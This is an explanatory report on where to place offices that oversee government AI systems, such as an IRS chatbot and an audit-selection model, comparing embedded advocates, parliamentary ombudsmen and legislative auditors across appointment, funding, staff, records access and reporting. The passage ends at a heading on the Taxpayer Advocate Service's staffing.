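# Where to place oversight of government AI: embedded advocates, external ombudsmen and legislative auditors compared

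## Three places to put an office that oversees government AI

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer the public's questions, choose whom to investigate and decide cases. Some office has to check that these systems work and that the people they harm have somewhere to complain. Many countries have had offices of this general kind for decades, and Sweden has had one for two centuries. Some are part of the agency they check, while others answer only to parliament, and people were arguing about where to place them long before computers existed.

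Suppose a tax office runs two AI systems. The first is an assistant on its website that answers questions about deductions and deadlines. The second is a model that scores tax returns and picks the ones that examiners will audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers chatbots like the first, and *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reported that their incorrect answers could lead people to file incorrect returns. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) had found the IRS's data on its chatbots too unreliable to show whether they work well.

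If the assistant misleads a taxpayer, they may find out when a bill arrives, and can then complain about a specific answer. But a taxpayer the model picks for audit gets a letter and probably never learns the score behind it. If the model picks one kind of household too often, no single taxpayer can tell, because the pattern shows only across thousands of returns.

Oversight of such systems therefore includes finding errors, which takes data and some skill, and providing redress, such as cancelling a penalty or reopening a case. It also includes reporting to someone who can have the system changed or switched off, perhaps the head of the agency, a minister or a legislative committee. Success at one task does not ensure success at the others. A caseworker can clear one taxpayer's penalty while the assistant keeps giving everyone else the same wrong answer.

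### The offices

An *embedded advocate* is an office inside an agency that takes the side of the people the agency deals with. The agency it belongs to and checks is its *host agency*. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS), led by the National Taxpayer Advocate, is the embedded advocate of the IRS. Under the Internal Revenue Code, it helps taxpayers resolve problems with the IRS, identifies where those problems arise, and proposes changes in practice or law.

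The National Taxpayer Advocate reports directly to the IRS Commissioner but also sends two reports a year to the tax-writing committees of the House and Senate. Nobody in the Treasury or the White House budget office may review these reports first, except for some statistical material. In June 2026, for example, ABC News' *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (2026) reported the Advocate's assessment that, after massive staff cuts, the IRS had done better than expected on refunds but not on phone service. Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) cites the direct reports as evidence that Congress expects the service to operate independently of the IRS. The law also requires local advocates to tell each taxpayer, at the first meeting, that their offices are independent of the rest of the IRS and report to Congress through the National Taxpayer Advocate, although the Advocate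 reports to the Commissioner as well.

An *external ombudsman* is an independent officer, usually chosen by parliament, who investigates complaints against public bodies and recommends remedies. Sweden's four Parliamentary Ombudsmen are the original case. The Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, appoints them, and they answer directly to it (Parliamentary Ombudsmen, *A Parliamentary agency*). Under their governing instruction (Parliamentary Ombudsmen 2023), they supervise state and municipal authorities and their staff, but not ministers or members of the Riksdag. They review complaints, carry out inspections and can open *own-initiative investigations*, which start without a complaint. An investigation usually ends in a published opinion on whether an official acted unlawfully or inappropriately, but the ombudsmen can also prosecute officials for crimes committed in office.

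A *legislative audit office* audits the executive and reports to the legislature. National audit offices of this kind are called supreme audit institutions. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), led by the Comptroller General, does this work for Congress. The U.S. Code's *Definitions and General Organization* makes it "independent of the executive departments". GAO examines programmes and does not act for individual taxpayers. In reviewing the audit-selection model, it would ask whether the model picks the right returns and whether the IRS can prove it.

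*Inspectors general* fall somewhere between these offices. They are US auditors and investigators who sit inside a department but outside its chain of operations, and they report both to its head and to Congress. TIGTA, which audits the IRS, is one example. Under the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* title, the Comptroller General appoints and supervises GAO's own inspector general, who must keep both the Comptroller General and Congress informed of fraud and other serious problems. Inspectors general do work like GAO's from a position like that of TAS. At the IRS, the National Taxpayer Advocate must consult TIGTA before starting any study so that the two do not duplicate each other's work.

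### Placement as five links

"Inside" and "outside" describe these positions only roughly. TAS is formally part of the IRS, but it sends its annual reports to Congress without the Commissioner's approval. An overseer's *placement* is easier to compare as five links: who appoints its head, who funds it, who employs its staff, who gives it access to records, and who receives its reports.

Each link lets someone influence the office's work. Whoever picks or dismisses the head can expect the head to pay some attention to their wishes. Whoever controls the budget can cut the staff an office needs to use its legal powers, even if those powers stay intact. An investigator whose next promotion depends on the agency's managers has a reason to go easy on a system those managers bought. The agency also normally holds the records an overseer would want, such as the tax assistant's conversation logs or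 the selection model's scores and test results. The reporting link determines who hears of a fault and whether anyone can soften the account before it reaches them.

British parliamentary practice has a similar list. An "Officer of Parliament", as de Vrieze (2019), in *Independent oversight institutions and regulatory agencies, and their relationship to parliament*, describes the status, has four features:

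- parliament takes part in the officer's appointment and dismissal;
- a statutory committee approves the budget;
- the officer reports to a particular select committee;
- the staff are independent of the civil service.

That list omits access to records, which may be the most important link for AI, since even a fully independent auditor without access to logs must rely on the agency's word. *Developing and Reforming Ombudsman Institutions* (2017), a guide from the International Ombudsman Institute, the worldwide association of ombudsman offices, covers all five links. It recommends access to every relevant document, including those that legal privilege might otherwise protect.

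The Swedish column of the table below takes the terms of office from *Lag om ändring i riksdagsordningen* (2023), an amending act in the official statute series, Svensk författningssamling, and the right to records from the constitutional article in the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Instrument of Government*. The American columns use the Congressional Research Service's *Taxpayer Advocate Service* (2022) for TAS's funding and an earlier report, Congressional Research Service (2005), for GAO's control over its own personnel.

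| Link | Taxpayer Advocate Service | Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsmen | Government Accountability Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Treasury Secretary appoints the head after consulting the IRS Commissioner and an oversight board; no term limit | The Riksdag elects each ombudsman, for up to six years at first and up to three on re-election | The President appoints the head with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends at least three names; one 15-year term |
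| Money | Comes entirely from the IRS's appropriation for taxpayer services | The Riksdag votes it; the Chief Parliamentary Ombudsman adopts the budget proposal | Congress votes it with the rest of the legislative branch's budget |
| Staff | IRS employees; the National Taxpayer Advocate appoints and can dismiss the local advocates | The Chief Parliamentary Ombudsman decides on staffing | The Comptroller General controls pay and personnel |
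| Records | No express right of access in the section that creates the office | Constitutional right to the records of courts and administrative authorities | Statutory right to agency records |
| Reporting | To the IRS Commissioner, and directly to two committees of Congress | To the Riksdag, yearly | To Congress |

The blank in the TAS column under records is a little surprising. The section of the tax code that creates the office instead lets local advocates withhold from the IRS what a taxpayer has told them, and even the fact that the taxpayer contacted them. TAS can presumably see much of what it does because it is part of the IRS and knows its procedures.

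The President selects the head of GAO, Congress's own audit office, even though GAO audits the branch the President leads. *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this incongruous and recommends changing it. The arrangement dates from the 1921 law that founded GAO, and Congress added the commission that recommends candidates only in 1980. Audit offices do not have to work this way. Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, elects its Auditor General for a single term of up to seven years, according to the English text of the Riksdag Act on Legislationline, a database of legislation.

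An office's category does not determine its links to parliament and the government. In De Vrieze's British material, for example, the National Audit Office and the Parliamentary Ombudsman are both Officers of Parliament, but Parliament votes the auditors' funding, while the Ombudsman has to negotiate a grant with the Treasury.

### Where the offices came from

Charles XII of Sweden created the first ombudsman in 1713. He was in Turkey, had been out of the country for almost 13 years, and his administration at home was in disarray. The Supreme Ombudsman was to make sure that judges and officials obeyed the law, and to prosecute those who did not. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809* describes how this royal post became the Chancellor of Justice in 1719 and how parliament later gained an ombudsman of its own. The Chancellor survives today as the government's ombudsman.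 After a later king was deposed in 1809, a new constitution gave the Riksdag its own ombudsman so that parliament would have some control over executive power. The new office was modelled on the royal one but was independent of the executive.

The Riksdag elected the first parliamentary ombudsman, Lars Augustin Mannerheim, in 1810. A law of the same year provided for auditors, also elected by the Riksdag, to scrutinise the civil service, the Bank of Sweden and the National Debt Office. Sweden therefore had an executive ombudsman, a parliamentary ombudsman and parliamentary auditors at the same time. Complaints from the public were a minor part of the parliamentary ombudsman's early work, though they now seem the main purpose of an ombudsman. The office received only about 8,000 in its first century. In *The Original Recipe*, Axberger (2009), then a serving ombudsman, asked whether the ombudsman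 represents parliament, the public at large, the person who complains or the cause of human rights, and answered that the office began as parliament's independent watchdog and remains so.

No other country copied it for more than a century. Finland, newly independent, put an ombudsman in its 1919 constitution. Denmark's first ombudsman took office in 1955 and then wrote and lectured widely about the post in English. New Zealand followed in 1962 and the United Kingdom in 1967. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Ombudsmen* (2009), links the spread to the number of countries writing new constitutions and to the growth of the welfare state, which gave officials a larger role in people's daily lives. In *A Worldwide Survey of Ombudsmen* (1997), the political scientist Donald Rowat counted 78 general ombudsmen with a legislative basis in 1983 and more than 190 in 1996, including regional and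 city offices. By then the United States had 21 state and city ombudsmen but no national one.

American federal agencies had their own complaint officers. The IRS, for example, started a Problem Resolution Program in 1977 for taxpayers who had got nowhere through the ordinary channels. Two years later it put the programme under a new Taxpayer Ombudsman, who was appointed by, and reported to, the Commissioner. According to the Congressional Research Service's history of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, critics objected that the programme's local staff answered to IRS managers rather than to the Ombudsman. Congress wrote the post into law in 1988, replaced it with a Taxpayer Advocate in 1996, and in 1998 gave the office its present name and more independence.

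### Who deserves the name of ombudsman

The word "ombudsman" spread faster than the institution did, and Rowat thought this dangerous. He set out four requirements that the classical office meets:

- a constitution or a law of the legislature creates it;
- it takes complaints from the public against any part of the administration;
- it acts as a place of appeal, usually after the complainant has already tried the agency;
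- it recommends remedies and publishes them if the agency refuses, but it cannot give binding decisions.

Public-sector ombudsman offices fall into four classes when measured against these requirements. A *general legislative* ombudsman meets all of them, and a *specialty legislative* ombudsman meets them for a single field, such as prisons. A *general executive* ombudsman is appointed by a president, governor or mayor. A *specialty executive* ombudsman usually works inside the agency that people complain about.

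Rowat objected to the executive kinds of ombudsman on grounds of incentives and appearances. The chief executive runs the administration that the complaints concern and can press the ombudsman to support it. The ombudsman owes the job to the chief executive and will be tempted to please. The appointment is often partisan as well. An ombudsman inside a single agency is in a worse position, because recommendations go only to the agency's head and will probably never become public if the head rejects them. Rowat therefore wanted to reserve the term ombudsman "systems" for legislative schemes. New Zealand had gone further with a 1991 law that forbids using the title without permission. Rowat conceded that it was too late for that in North America, where the most one could ask was that an adjective before "ombudsman" accurately describe the office.

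This reasoning about incentives is hard to fault, but the survey classifies and counts offices without testing whether executive appointees side with agencies more often. Its classification also fits the IRS poorly. Rowat listed the Taxpayer Ombudsman as *legislative* because Congress had mandated the office, although the IRS Commissioner chose the ombudsman. The office thus meets Rowat's first requirement, which concerns who founded it, but does not resolve the worry behind that requirement, which concerns who picks the person in charge. The founder and the appointer are still different bodies for TAS today. Rowat seems to have accepted this gap, since he recommended legislation as a safeguard even where an executive officer continues to make the appointment.

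A year later, Gottehrer and Hostina's *Essential Characteristics of a Classical Ombudsman* (1998) set a stricter standard. It named four "irreducible minimum characteristics": independence, impartiality and fairness, a credible review process, and confidentiality. Under each it listed the legal provisions that produce it, which cover the five links almost one by one. A legislative body, preferably by more than a simple majority, appoints the ombudsman for a long fixed term and can remove the holder only for cause. The office accounts for its money directly to the legislature. The ombudsman has sole power to hire and dismiss staff, has access to records and premises, and can publish findings.

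Few real offices would meet every criterion. Even Sweden's ombudsmen can lose their posts if they lose the Riksdag's confidence, a looser ground than the specified causes Gottehrer and Hostina had in mind. TAS falls much further short because a cabinet member appoints its head and its jurisdiction covers only one agency, while a classical ombudsman's should be general. The International Ombudsman Institute's definition of a voting member, which Gottehrer and Hostina reprinted, also excluded single-agency offices, but by 2009 its membership criteria allowed a remit of one or several public authorities.

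TAS also differs from the classical model in ways that are not weaknesses. It can issue a Taxpayer Assistance Order, which requires the IRS to take or stop an action unless the Commissioner or a deputy overrules it, whereas a classical ombudsman can only recommend. TAS is also an advocate. Gottehrer and Hostina insist that an ombudsman is not, and may argue for a complainant's remedy only after an investigation has shown the complaint to be justified. TAS would therefore start by trying to help somebody whom the tax assistant misled, while an ombudsman would first investigate who was right. The contrast is probably milder in daily work. Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, holds that TAS employees keep their independence within the IRS by examining the facts of each case impartially, and that some conflict with the IRS is still inevitable.

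## Appointment, dismissal and capture

Nina Olson's claim that advocates inside the IRS can judge each case impartially is easiest to believe when they have nothing to lose by it. *Capture* occurs when an overseer's judgment bends towards the interests of the body it checks or of those who control it. It does not require a bribe or an order. An overseer who softens a finding to keep a useful contact or a chance of promotion may sincerely think the softer version is fairer.

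### How an overseer's judgment bends

Suppose an analyst working for the tax office's embedded advocate notices that the office's AI model picks too many low-income families for audit, and drafts a passage on this for the advocate's annual report. Several people can weaken the passage without anyone giving an improper instruction.

An embedded advocate may have spent twenty years at the agency and hope to return to a senior post there. The executives who bought the model would have a say in that promotion, so the advocate might ask for more evidence than usual before criticizing the model, or put the criticism in a private memo.

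Agency executives can also influence the advocate's staff if they approve their ratings and bonuses, because they can reward those who cause little trouble. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Clarify That the National Taxpayer Advocate May Hire Legal Counsel*, one of its proposals to Congress, reports that IRS executives have in recent years reviewed and approved the ratings of the service's senior leaders. The service worries that this could favor "team players" over assertive advocates, but it gives no example of a leader whom the IRS marked down.

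An advocate without lawyers has to ask the agency's lawyers whether the agency is legally required to give an audited family any explanation of the family's score. Those lawyers may already have advised the agency that it isn't, and would have to contradict their own advice to support the advocate.

Finally, an inside office depends on the goodwill of colleagues, who can stop sending it drafts, answering its questions and inviting it to meetings. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who ran the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security in 2010 and 2011, describes in *Infiltrate the NSA* how an agency can sideline an internal critic by dropping it from distribution lists, or by inviting it to meetings and then ignoring it. An advocate who will need colleagues' help on later cases therefore has a reason not to press the current one.

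### The 1998 reform of the Taxpayer Advocate

Congress dealt with some of these pressures at the IRS in 1998. The year before, the National Commission on Restructuring the Internal Revenue Service, which Congress had created, reported that many in Congress did not see the Taxpayer Advocate as independent. The Commission said this was partly because the office was inside the IRS and partly because only career IRS employees had held the post.

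This argument was about how the office looked, and it did not require evidence that any particular Advocate had favoured the IRS. Incentives also support the argument. A career executive has old colleagues to protect and possibly a next job to think about, and outsiders cannot tell whether either affected a decision.

Under the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998, nobody who worked for the IRS in the previous two years can become National Taxpayer Advocate, and whoever takes the post must agree not to work for the IRS for five years after leaving it. Time spent in the Advocate's own office does not count, so a member of its staff can still be appointed. The Act also requires experience in representing individual taxpayers, which few career IRS executives would have.

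The Act also moved the local staff from the control of IRS managers to that of the National Taxpayer Advocate. Local advocates' offices can keep phone lines and postal addresses separate from the IRS's.

The employment bars are a good safeguard against an Advocate favoring the IRS in the hope of a job there, but a departing Advocate can still join another part of the Treasury or a company that sells software to the IRS. The Treasury Secretary, who is the IRS Commissioner's superior, still appoints the Advocate, and the tax code gives the Advocate no protection against dismissal. Angering the Treasury could therefore still hurt the Advocate's career.

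### National staff and lawyers

The 1998 Act also left a gap that matters a good deal for AI. It gives the Advocate power over employees of local offices only. The conference report, in which House and Senate negotiators explained the final bill, describes that power as covering any employee of the Advocate's office, but the statute prevails over the report.

Local staff mostly handle individual cases, and would take a complaint that the tax assistant misled a taxpayer. The national office employs the researchers, the attorney-advisors and the people who press for changes in IRS policy, so a study showing that the audit model singles out one kind of household would come from there. The 1998 Act does not protect these national staff, even though, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service argues, they are the employees most likely to clash with senior IRS officials.

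The dispute over lawyers has lasted longer. The Senate's version of the 1998 bill let the Advocate appoint a counsel who would report only to the Advocate. The final version dropped this, although the conference report recorded that the negotiators intended the Advocate to be able to hire and consult counsel. From 2004, with the Commissioner's approval, the Advocate's office employed its own attorney-advisors. In 2015 the IRS refused, for the first time, a routine request to replace some who had left. It cited a Treasury directive that keeps all attorney positions in the department's Legal Division unless the General Counsel grants a waiver. The directive exempts the inspectors general and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, but not the Advocate.

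The Advocate asked for a similar exemption in a November 2016 memo, and the IRS later turned down another hiring request. The refusals also covered promotions, so good lawyers already in the office could not move up, and more of them left. The Advocate's office has since hired lawyers under the title "Legal Administrative Specialist". Many ambitious lawyers do not want that post, and a search for attorney positions on the government's jobs site would probably miss it.

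Treasury's General Counsel maintains that the hiring would require a change in the statute. A single legal division has some merit, because taxpayers would be unsure what the law is if a tax agency's lawyers contradicted one another in public. Lawyers in the IRS Chief Counsel's office must settle their disagreements internally and then present a single position. But that makes them poor advisers to someone whose job is to question the IRS. If the Chief Counsel has concluded that taxpayers rely on the AI assistant at their own risk, an Advocate who wants to argue the opposite has to get help from an office already committed to that conclusion.

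Two bills in Congress would settle the matter. H.R. 997, the National Taxpayer Advocate Enhancement Act of 2025, would let the Advocate appoint counsel who report directly to the Advocate. The House Ways and Means Committee (2025), in its one-page summary, calls the present arrangement a potential conflict of interest that harms taxpayers. The House passed the bill 385 to 0 on 31 March 2025, with 45 members not voting, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby. The bill's full title describes the change as conforming the tax code to the intent that the negotiators stated in 1998, so the House in effect took the Advocate's side in the argument with the General Counsel. The Senate referred the bill to the Finance Committee, where another tracker, PolicySoup, still listed it in June 2026.

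Senators Crapo and Wyden, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the second bill, the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, on 26 February 2026. According to a law-firm alert on LexBlog, section 401 would let the Advocate hire lawyers directly, but their interpretations would not bind the Treasury. That seems a fair answer to the worry about contradictory advice. Section 402 would extend the Advocate's personnel authority to the national office. H.R. 997 has no such provision, so if the Senate passed that bill, it would solve the problem of lawyers but leave IRS executives rating the people who study IRS systems. The Senate bill was still a proposal in April 2026. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

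Having lawyers would not make the Advocate's legal views prevail. *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (Sinnar 2015) studied three offices that monitor rights in US security agencies. It found that when such offices challenged the executive's reading of the law, they often lost to agency counsel or the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, even though many had lawyers among their leaders and staff. Lawyers would probably help the Advocate at an earlier stage, by enabling it to work out an independent position and put it before Congress.

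### Choosing and removing overseers

An outside office avoids the IRS's promotion system, but someone still has to choose its head, and someone can usually remove them. The most detailed international standard for ombudsmen is the Venice Principles, drawn up in 2019 by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Under these principles, parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman by a qualified majority (more than a simple majority) after a public call for candidates. The ombudsman's term should be longer than the appointing body's. It should preferably be a single term of at least seven years and, if renewable, should be renewable only once.

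The qualified majority matters because the government in a parliamentary system usually has an ordinary majority. If that majority can elect an ombudsman alone, the ombudsman may be the government's choice, whatever the constitution says about independence. If the election requires a two-thirds majority, the opposition normally has to agree. The principles also require at least as large a majority to remove an ombudsman as to elect one, and they allow removal only for incapacity or misconduct.

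The rules on removal vary more than the offices' formal status would suggest:

| Head of office | Who can remove them | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| National Taxpayer Advocate | Presumably the Treasury Secretary, who makes the appointment | The tax code lists none |
| Inspector general of a US department | The President | Any, after 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons |
| Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsman | The Riksdag | Loss of the Riksdag's confidence |
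| Ombudsman under the Venice Principles | Parliament, or a court at parliament's request | Incapacity or misconduct, narrowly interpreted |
| Comptroller General | Congress, by impeachment or by joint resolution | For a joint resolution: permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude |

Sweden's written rules fall short of the Venice standard on the grounds for removal and the length of the term. An ombudsman who hopes for re-election also has some reason to please the Riksdag, though custom may protect ombudsmen better than the written rules do.

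The Comptroller General has the strongest formal protection in the table. Removal by joint resolution requires either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so neither Congress nor the President can easily remove a Comptroller General alone. Both parties have strong reason to fight over the appointment because they will have little chance to influence the appointee during the 15-year term.

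### The succession at GAO

That choice came up on 29 December 2025, when Gene Dodaro's term ended. By law, the outgoing Comptroller General names an acting successor, so the President does not make the temporary appointment. Orice Williams Brown took over the next day. According to GAO's *Comptroller General* page, an acting head exercises all the powers of the post until the Senate confirms someone. *One of the last remaining checks on presidential power is leaving office*, by the Washington watchdog group CREW, notes that presidents have historically chosen the permanent head from the bipartisan congressional commission's list.

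Earlier successions were slow. After Charles Bowsher retired in 1996, the Senate did not confirm David Walker until 1998. When Walker left early, in 2008, Dodaro ran the office as acting head for more than two years before the commission made its recommendations. Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) quoted Walker as expecting Congress to move faster this time, perhaps within six months, because of tensions between GAO and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In January 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026) urged Republican senators to fill the post before the November election, citing the influence the appointee would have for 15 years.

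Congress did not find a new leader for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) before the election, then tried to do so in a few weeks. *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026) reported that members had 24 hours to find candidates, and that top Democrats called the process a "sham". The bipartisan process had collapsed by 13 November, according to *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026). Three days later, President Trump chose Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director (Heckman, 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*). A Senate committee aide complained that the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan procedure (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*).

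GAO has challenged the administration's spending and its changes to the federal workforce, and OMB is central to both. OMB also issues the government-wide rules on how federal agencies use AI, so Ueland, its former deputy, would oversee audits of rules from his old office. He answered that he would oversee the administration he had helped to run and that he had barely discussed the job with his boss, the budget director Russ Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *'I'm not here as a plant.'*).

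He may mean it. Once in office he would not need the President's approval, and the 15-year term exists to make that kind of change of loyalty possible. But Congress set a stricter rule on prior employment for the Taxpayer Advocate, an embedded office, than for its own auditor. A mid-level IRS employee must wait two years before becoming the Advocate, while a senior White House official can move directly to the office that audits the White House's programmes.

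A Senate committee had advanced Ueland's nomination to run GAO by 1 December 2026, but the retiring Republican senator Thom Tillis was keeping it out of an en bloc vote, in which the Senate confirms many nominees together (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*). Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has promised that a Democratic majority would run a bipartisan process (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*). Whether GAO is led by Ueland or by someone with support from both parties may therefore depend on a few weeks of Senate floor time.

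### The dismissal of inspectors general

Inspectors general had much weaker protection to begin with. The President has always been able to remove those he appoints. Congress tried to make removal slower and more embarrassing by requiring 30 days' notice, and in 2022 it required the notice to give detailed reasons specific to the case. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities, without giving Congress the required notice or reasons.

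Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, concluded that the President had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that reinstatement would achieve little because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice requirement protected Congress's right to an explanation more than it protected anyone's job, and in this case Congress did not get the explanation.

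After the Supreme Court ruled on the removal of agency heads in the Slaughter case, a federal appeals court considered the President's bid to remove members of two small boards, as Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. These cases do not directly concern inspectors general, who never had the protection at issue. But they affect whether Congress could give inspectors general a stronger protection than notice, such as dismissal only for misconduct.

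Another case might affect lower-ranking staff. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026) describes an appeal over the firing of two immigration judges that could have significant consequences for federal workers. These workers include the staff of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, whose ordinary civil service rights currently give them some of the security that their office's own statute does not.

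An inspector general who has seen others dismissed can be deterred from writing a critical report without any explicit warning. Auditors who report to a legislature are safer from this threat, since the President cannot dismiss the Comptroller General or any of the auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

### What an inside office gives up for influence

Everything so far favours distance from the agency, but an office close to it can hear about decisions in time to change them. *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger, 2014) gives the fullest account of how that works. The title refers to offices that Congress or a president places inside an agency to look after a value that the agency's main mission tends to push aside, such as civil rights in a security department. The Taxpayer Advocate also fits this description, because it looks after fairness to taxpayers inside an agency whose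 main mission is collecting tax.

These offices usually cannot overrule anyone. Schlanger's 2013 draft of *Offices of Goodness* lists what they can do: join working groups, review documents before release, give advice and training, investigate complaints, and report to Congress. She argues that they have to avoid both impotence and capture by their colleagues. Colleagues stop consulting an office that keeps its distance, but they press one that takes part in everything to approve whatever they are discussing. Schlanger thinks capture results as much from wanting to get along with colleagues and win their approval as from ambition.

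Some of this trade is explicit. An agency that wants its civil rights office to endorse a programme publicly may change the programme to get the endorsement. In the case of the tax assistant, the embedded advocate might agree to support the launch if the IRS adds a warning and a route to a human. Taxpayers would be better off, but the advocate would have vouched for the assistant. If the advocate then writes a harsh report when complaints come in a year later, people will ask why the advocate approved the assistant.

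Most of Schlanger's remedies concern staffing. She wants such offices to hire from advocacy groups, send staff to outside events where critics will ask them hard questions, and offer careers in which commitment to the office's values helps rather than hurts. Hiring outsiders can be hard. The director of the new civil liberties office at the National Security Agency (NSA) filled five posts from within the agency, partly because clearing outsiders for secret work takes months, and had brought in only one privacy expert from elsewhere. The Taxpayer Advocate can recruit outsiders more easily, since many people in tax clinics and private practice have represented taxpayers. Lawyers are harder to recruit, though, because the office cannot hire them to work as lawyers.

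The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, reviewing Schlanger's article for Jotwell, found the case studies more encouraging than she did. He argued that organisations have limited attention and often neglect a value simply because nobody involved in a decision thinks of it, and that one person who takes part in the discussion can fix this without any power. He accepted that such a person is helpless against deliberate abuse. This distinction seems right, and it applies well to AI. Engineers who build a tax assistant may never have considered what happens to a person who relies on a wrong answer, and an advocate who raises this early could prevent a lot of harm. But if the agency's leaders know that the audit model is unfair and keep it because it brings in money, the advocate will achieve little by raising the problem again.

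In *What's Behind DHS's Abuses*, Schlanger credits her old office with a key role in better rules against sexual abuse in immigration detention. Its staff also raised the alarm inside the government when officials separated families at the border without recording where the children's relatives were. But she concedes that the office could never stop a decision that top officials were determined to carry out. In early 2025, its employees tried to survive by being agreeable. Several told ProPublica that they had watched their language, hesitated to open complaints on contentious cases, and presented their work as keeping the department out of legal trouble. They gave up some of their commitment without gaining influence, and the department closed the office in March anyway.

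Sinnar compares two kinds of oversight office and cautiously favours the more distant one. She separates "internal advisors", such as Schlanger's office, from "external reviewers", who examine programmes after they have begun and speak fairly freely to Congress and the public. Advisors could make small changes to a policy but rarely reverse it. Reviewers sometimes could, by giving legislators, courts and the public information that these groups used to apply pressure. The Justice Department's inspector general did this regularly for at least a decade. Advisors were also more prone to *mission drift*, in which an office begins to serve the agency's goals in place of its own, as when Schlanger's former office turned some of its civil rights outreach towards counterterrorism.

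Three case studies from security agencies cannot settle the matter for a tax authority, because secrecy in those agencies cuts an inside office off from many of its usual allies. Sinnar's evidence supports some distance between an oversight office and the agency's managers. But all of her "external" reviewers belonged to the executive branch, so her evidence does not show whether moving an office to the legislature adds anything.

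### Pressure from the legislature

Moving oversight to the legislature gives the overseer a different set of people to please. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which concerned a law that gave the Comptroller General a role in deciding automatic budget cuts. The Court struck down that role because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, which the majority thought made the officeholder subservient to Congress and unfit to exercise executive power. Justice White, dissenting, thought the danger was imaginary because Congress could remove the officeholder only on limited grounds and the President could veto the removal. Congress had never removed a Comptroller General, which supported his view.

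Requests are probably a more practical way to influence GAO than removal. GAO does most of its work because a law or a member of Congress has asked for it, and its protocols put legal mandates and requests from committee leaders ahead of requests from other members. A majority that likes a department's AI programme can avoid an awkward audit by not asking for one. Members can also frame a request around the question that suits them, and can ask GAO to hold back a finished report for up to 30 days. GAO's auditors may therefore report honestly on the systems they examine and still give a skewed picture of the government's AI, because they examined the wrong ones.

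GAO has partial defences. It treats requests from a committee's senior minority member the same as those from the chair, so the opposition can ask for an audit the majority would rather avoid, and the Comptroller General can begin some work without a request. Ombudsmen depend less on legislators for their caseload, since complaints come from the public and many ombudsmen can open investigations on their own initiative. They are more exposed to political pressure through their election and re-election.

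An oversight body also needs someone to check it, which is harder when it is independent of the legislature. *The Challenges of Independence, Accountability and Governance in the Ombudsman Sector* (Thompson, 2020) examined this problem in a draft British bill for a single Public Service Ombudsman. The bill borrowed heavily from the arrangements for the head of the National Audit Office but varied the rules on appointment and corporate governance. Parliament cannot correct a lazy or biased ombudsman if it may never question them, but if it may ask about individual cases, it can put pressure on the office when a finding embarrasses the government.

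## Budgets and survival

Budget cuts can weaken an overseer without changing its legal independence. A Comptroller General whom the President cannot dismiss still has to pay auditors, and an ombudsman with a right to all records still needs staff to read them. Tight budgets are a bigger problem for AI oversight because people who can test an audit-selection model can usually earn more outside government.

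An oversight office can lose money or staff when its host agency wants to spend the funds on something else. It can also lose them when the wider executive, such as a president, budget office or finance ministry, cuts or freezes many agencies at once, or when the legislature votes a smaller sum. A safeguard against one of these may not protect against the others, as TAS found in 2025.

### How the money reaches each office

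The IRS drafts a budget request that covers TAS, the Treasury and OMB revise it, and the President sends it to Congress. Congress then appropriates money for taxpayer services, OMB releases it to the IRS in instalments, and the IRS gives TAS its share.

GAO avoids most of this. The President must include the legislative branch's requests in the national budget without changing them, and OMB has no say in when the legislative branch receives its money.

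Britain's finance ministry, the Treasury, negotiates the Parliamentary Ombudsman's grant and is also a department the Ombudsman can investigate. The National Audit Office instead submits its budget estimate to the Public Accounts Commission, a statutory committee of MPs. The commission must consider the Treasury's advice, but it decides what figure to put to the House of Commons.

| Office | Who shapes the request | Who votes the money | Who else can hold it back |
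|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer Advocate Service | The IRS, the Treasury and OMB | Congress, with a minimum for TAS | OMB, and the IRS for anything above the minimum |
| UK Parliamentary Ombudsman | The Ombudsman and the Treasury | Parliament | The Treasury, when it negotiates the grant |
| Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsmen | The Chief Parliamentary Ombudsman | The Riksdag | Nobody in the government |
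| UK National Audit Office | The office and the Public Accounts Commission | The House of Commons | Nobody in the government |
| GAO | GAO | Congress | Nobody in the executive |

### Why a minimum budget did not protect TAS's staff

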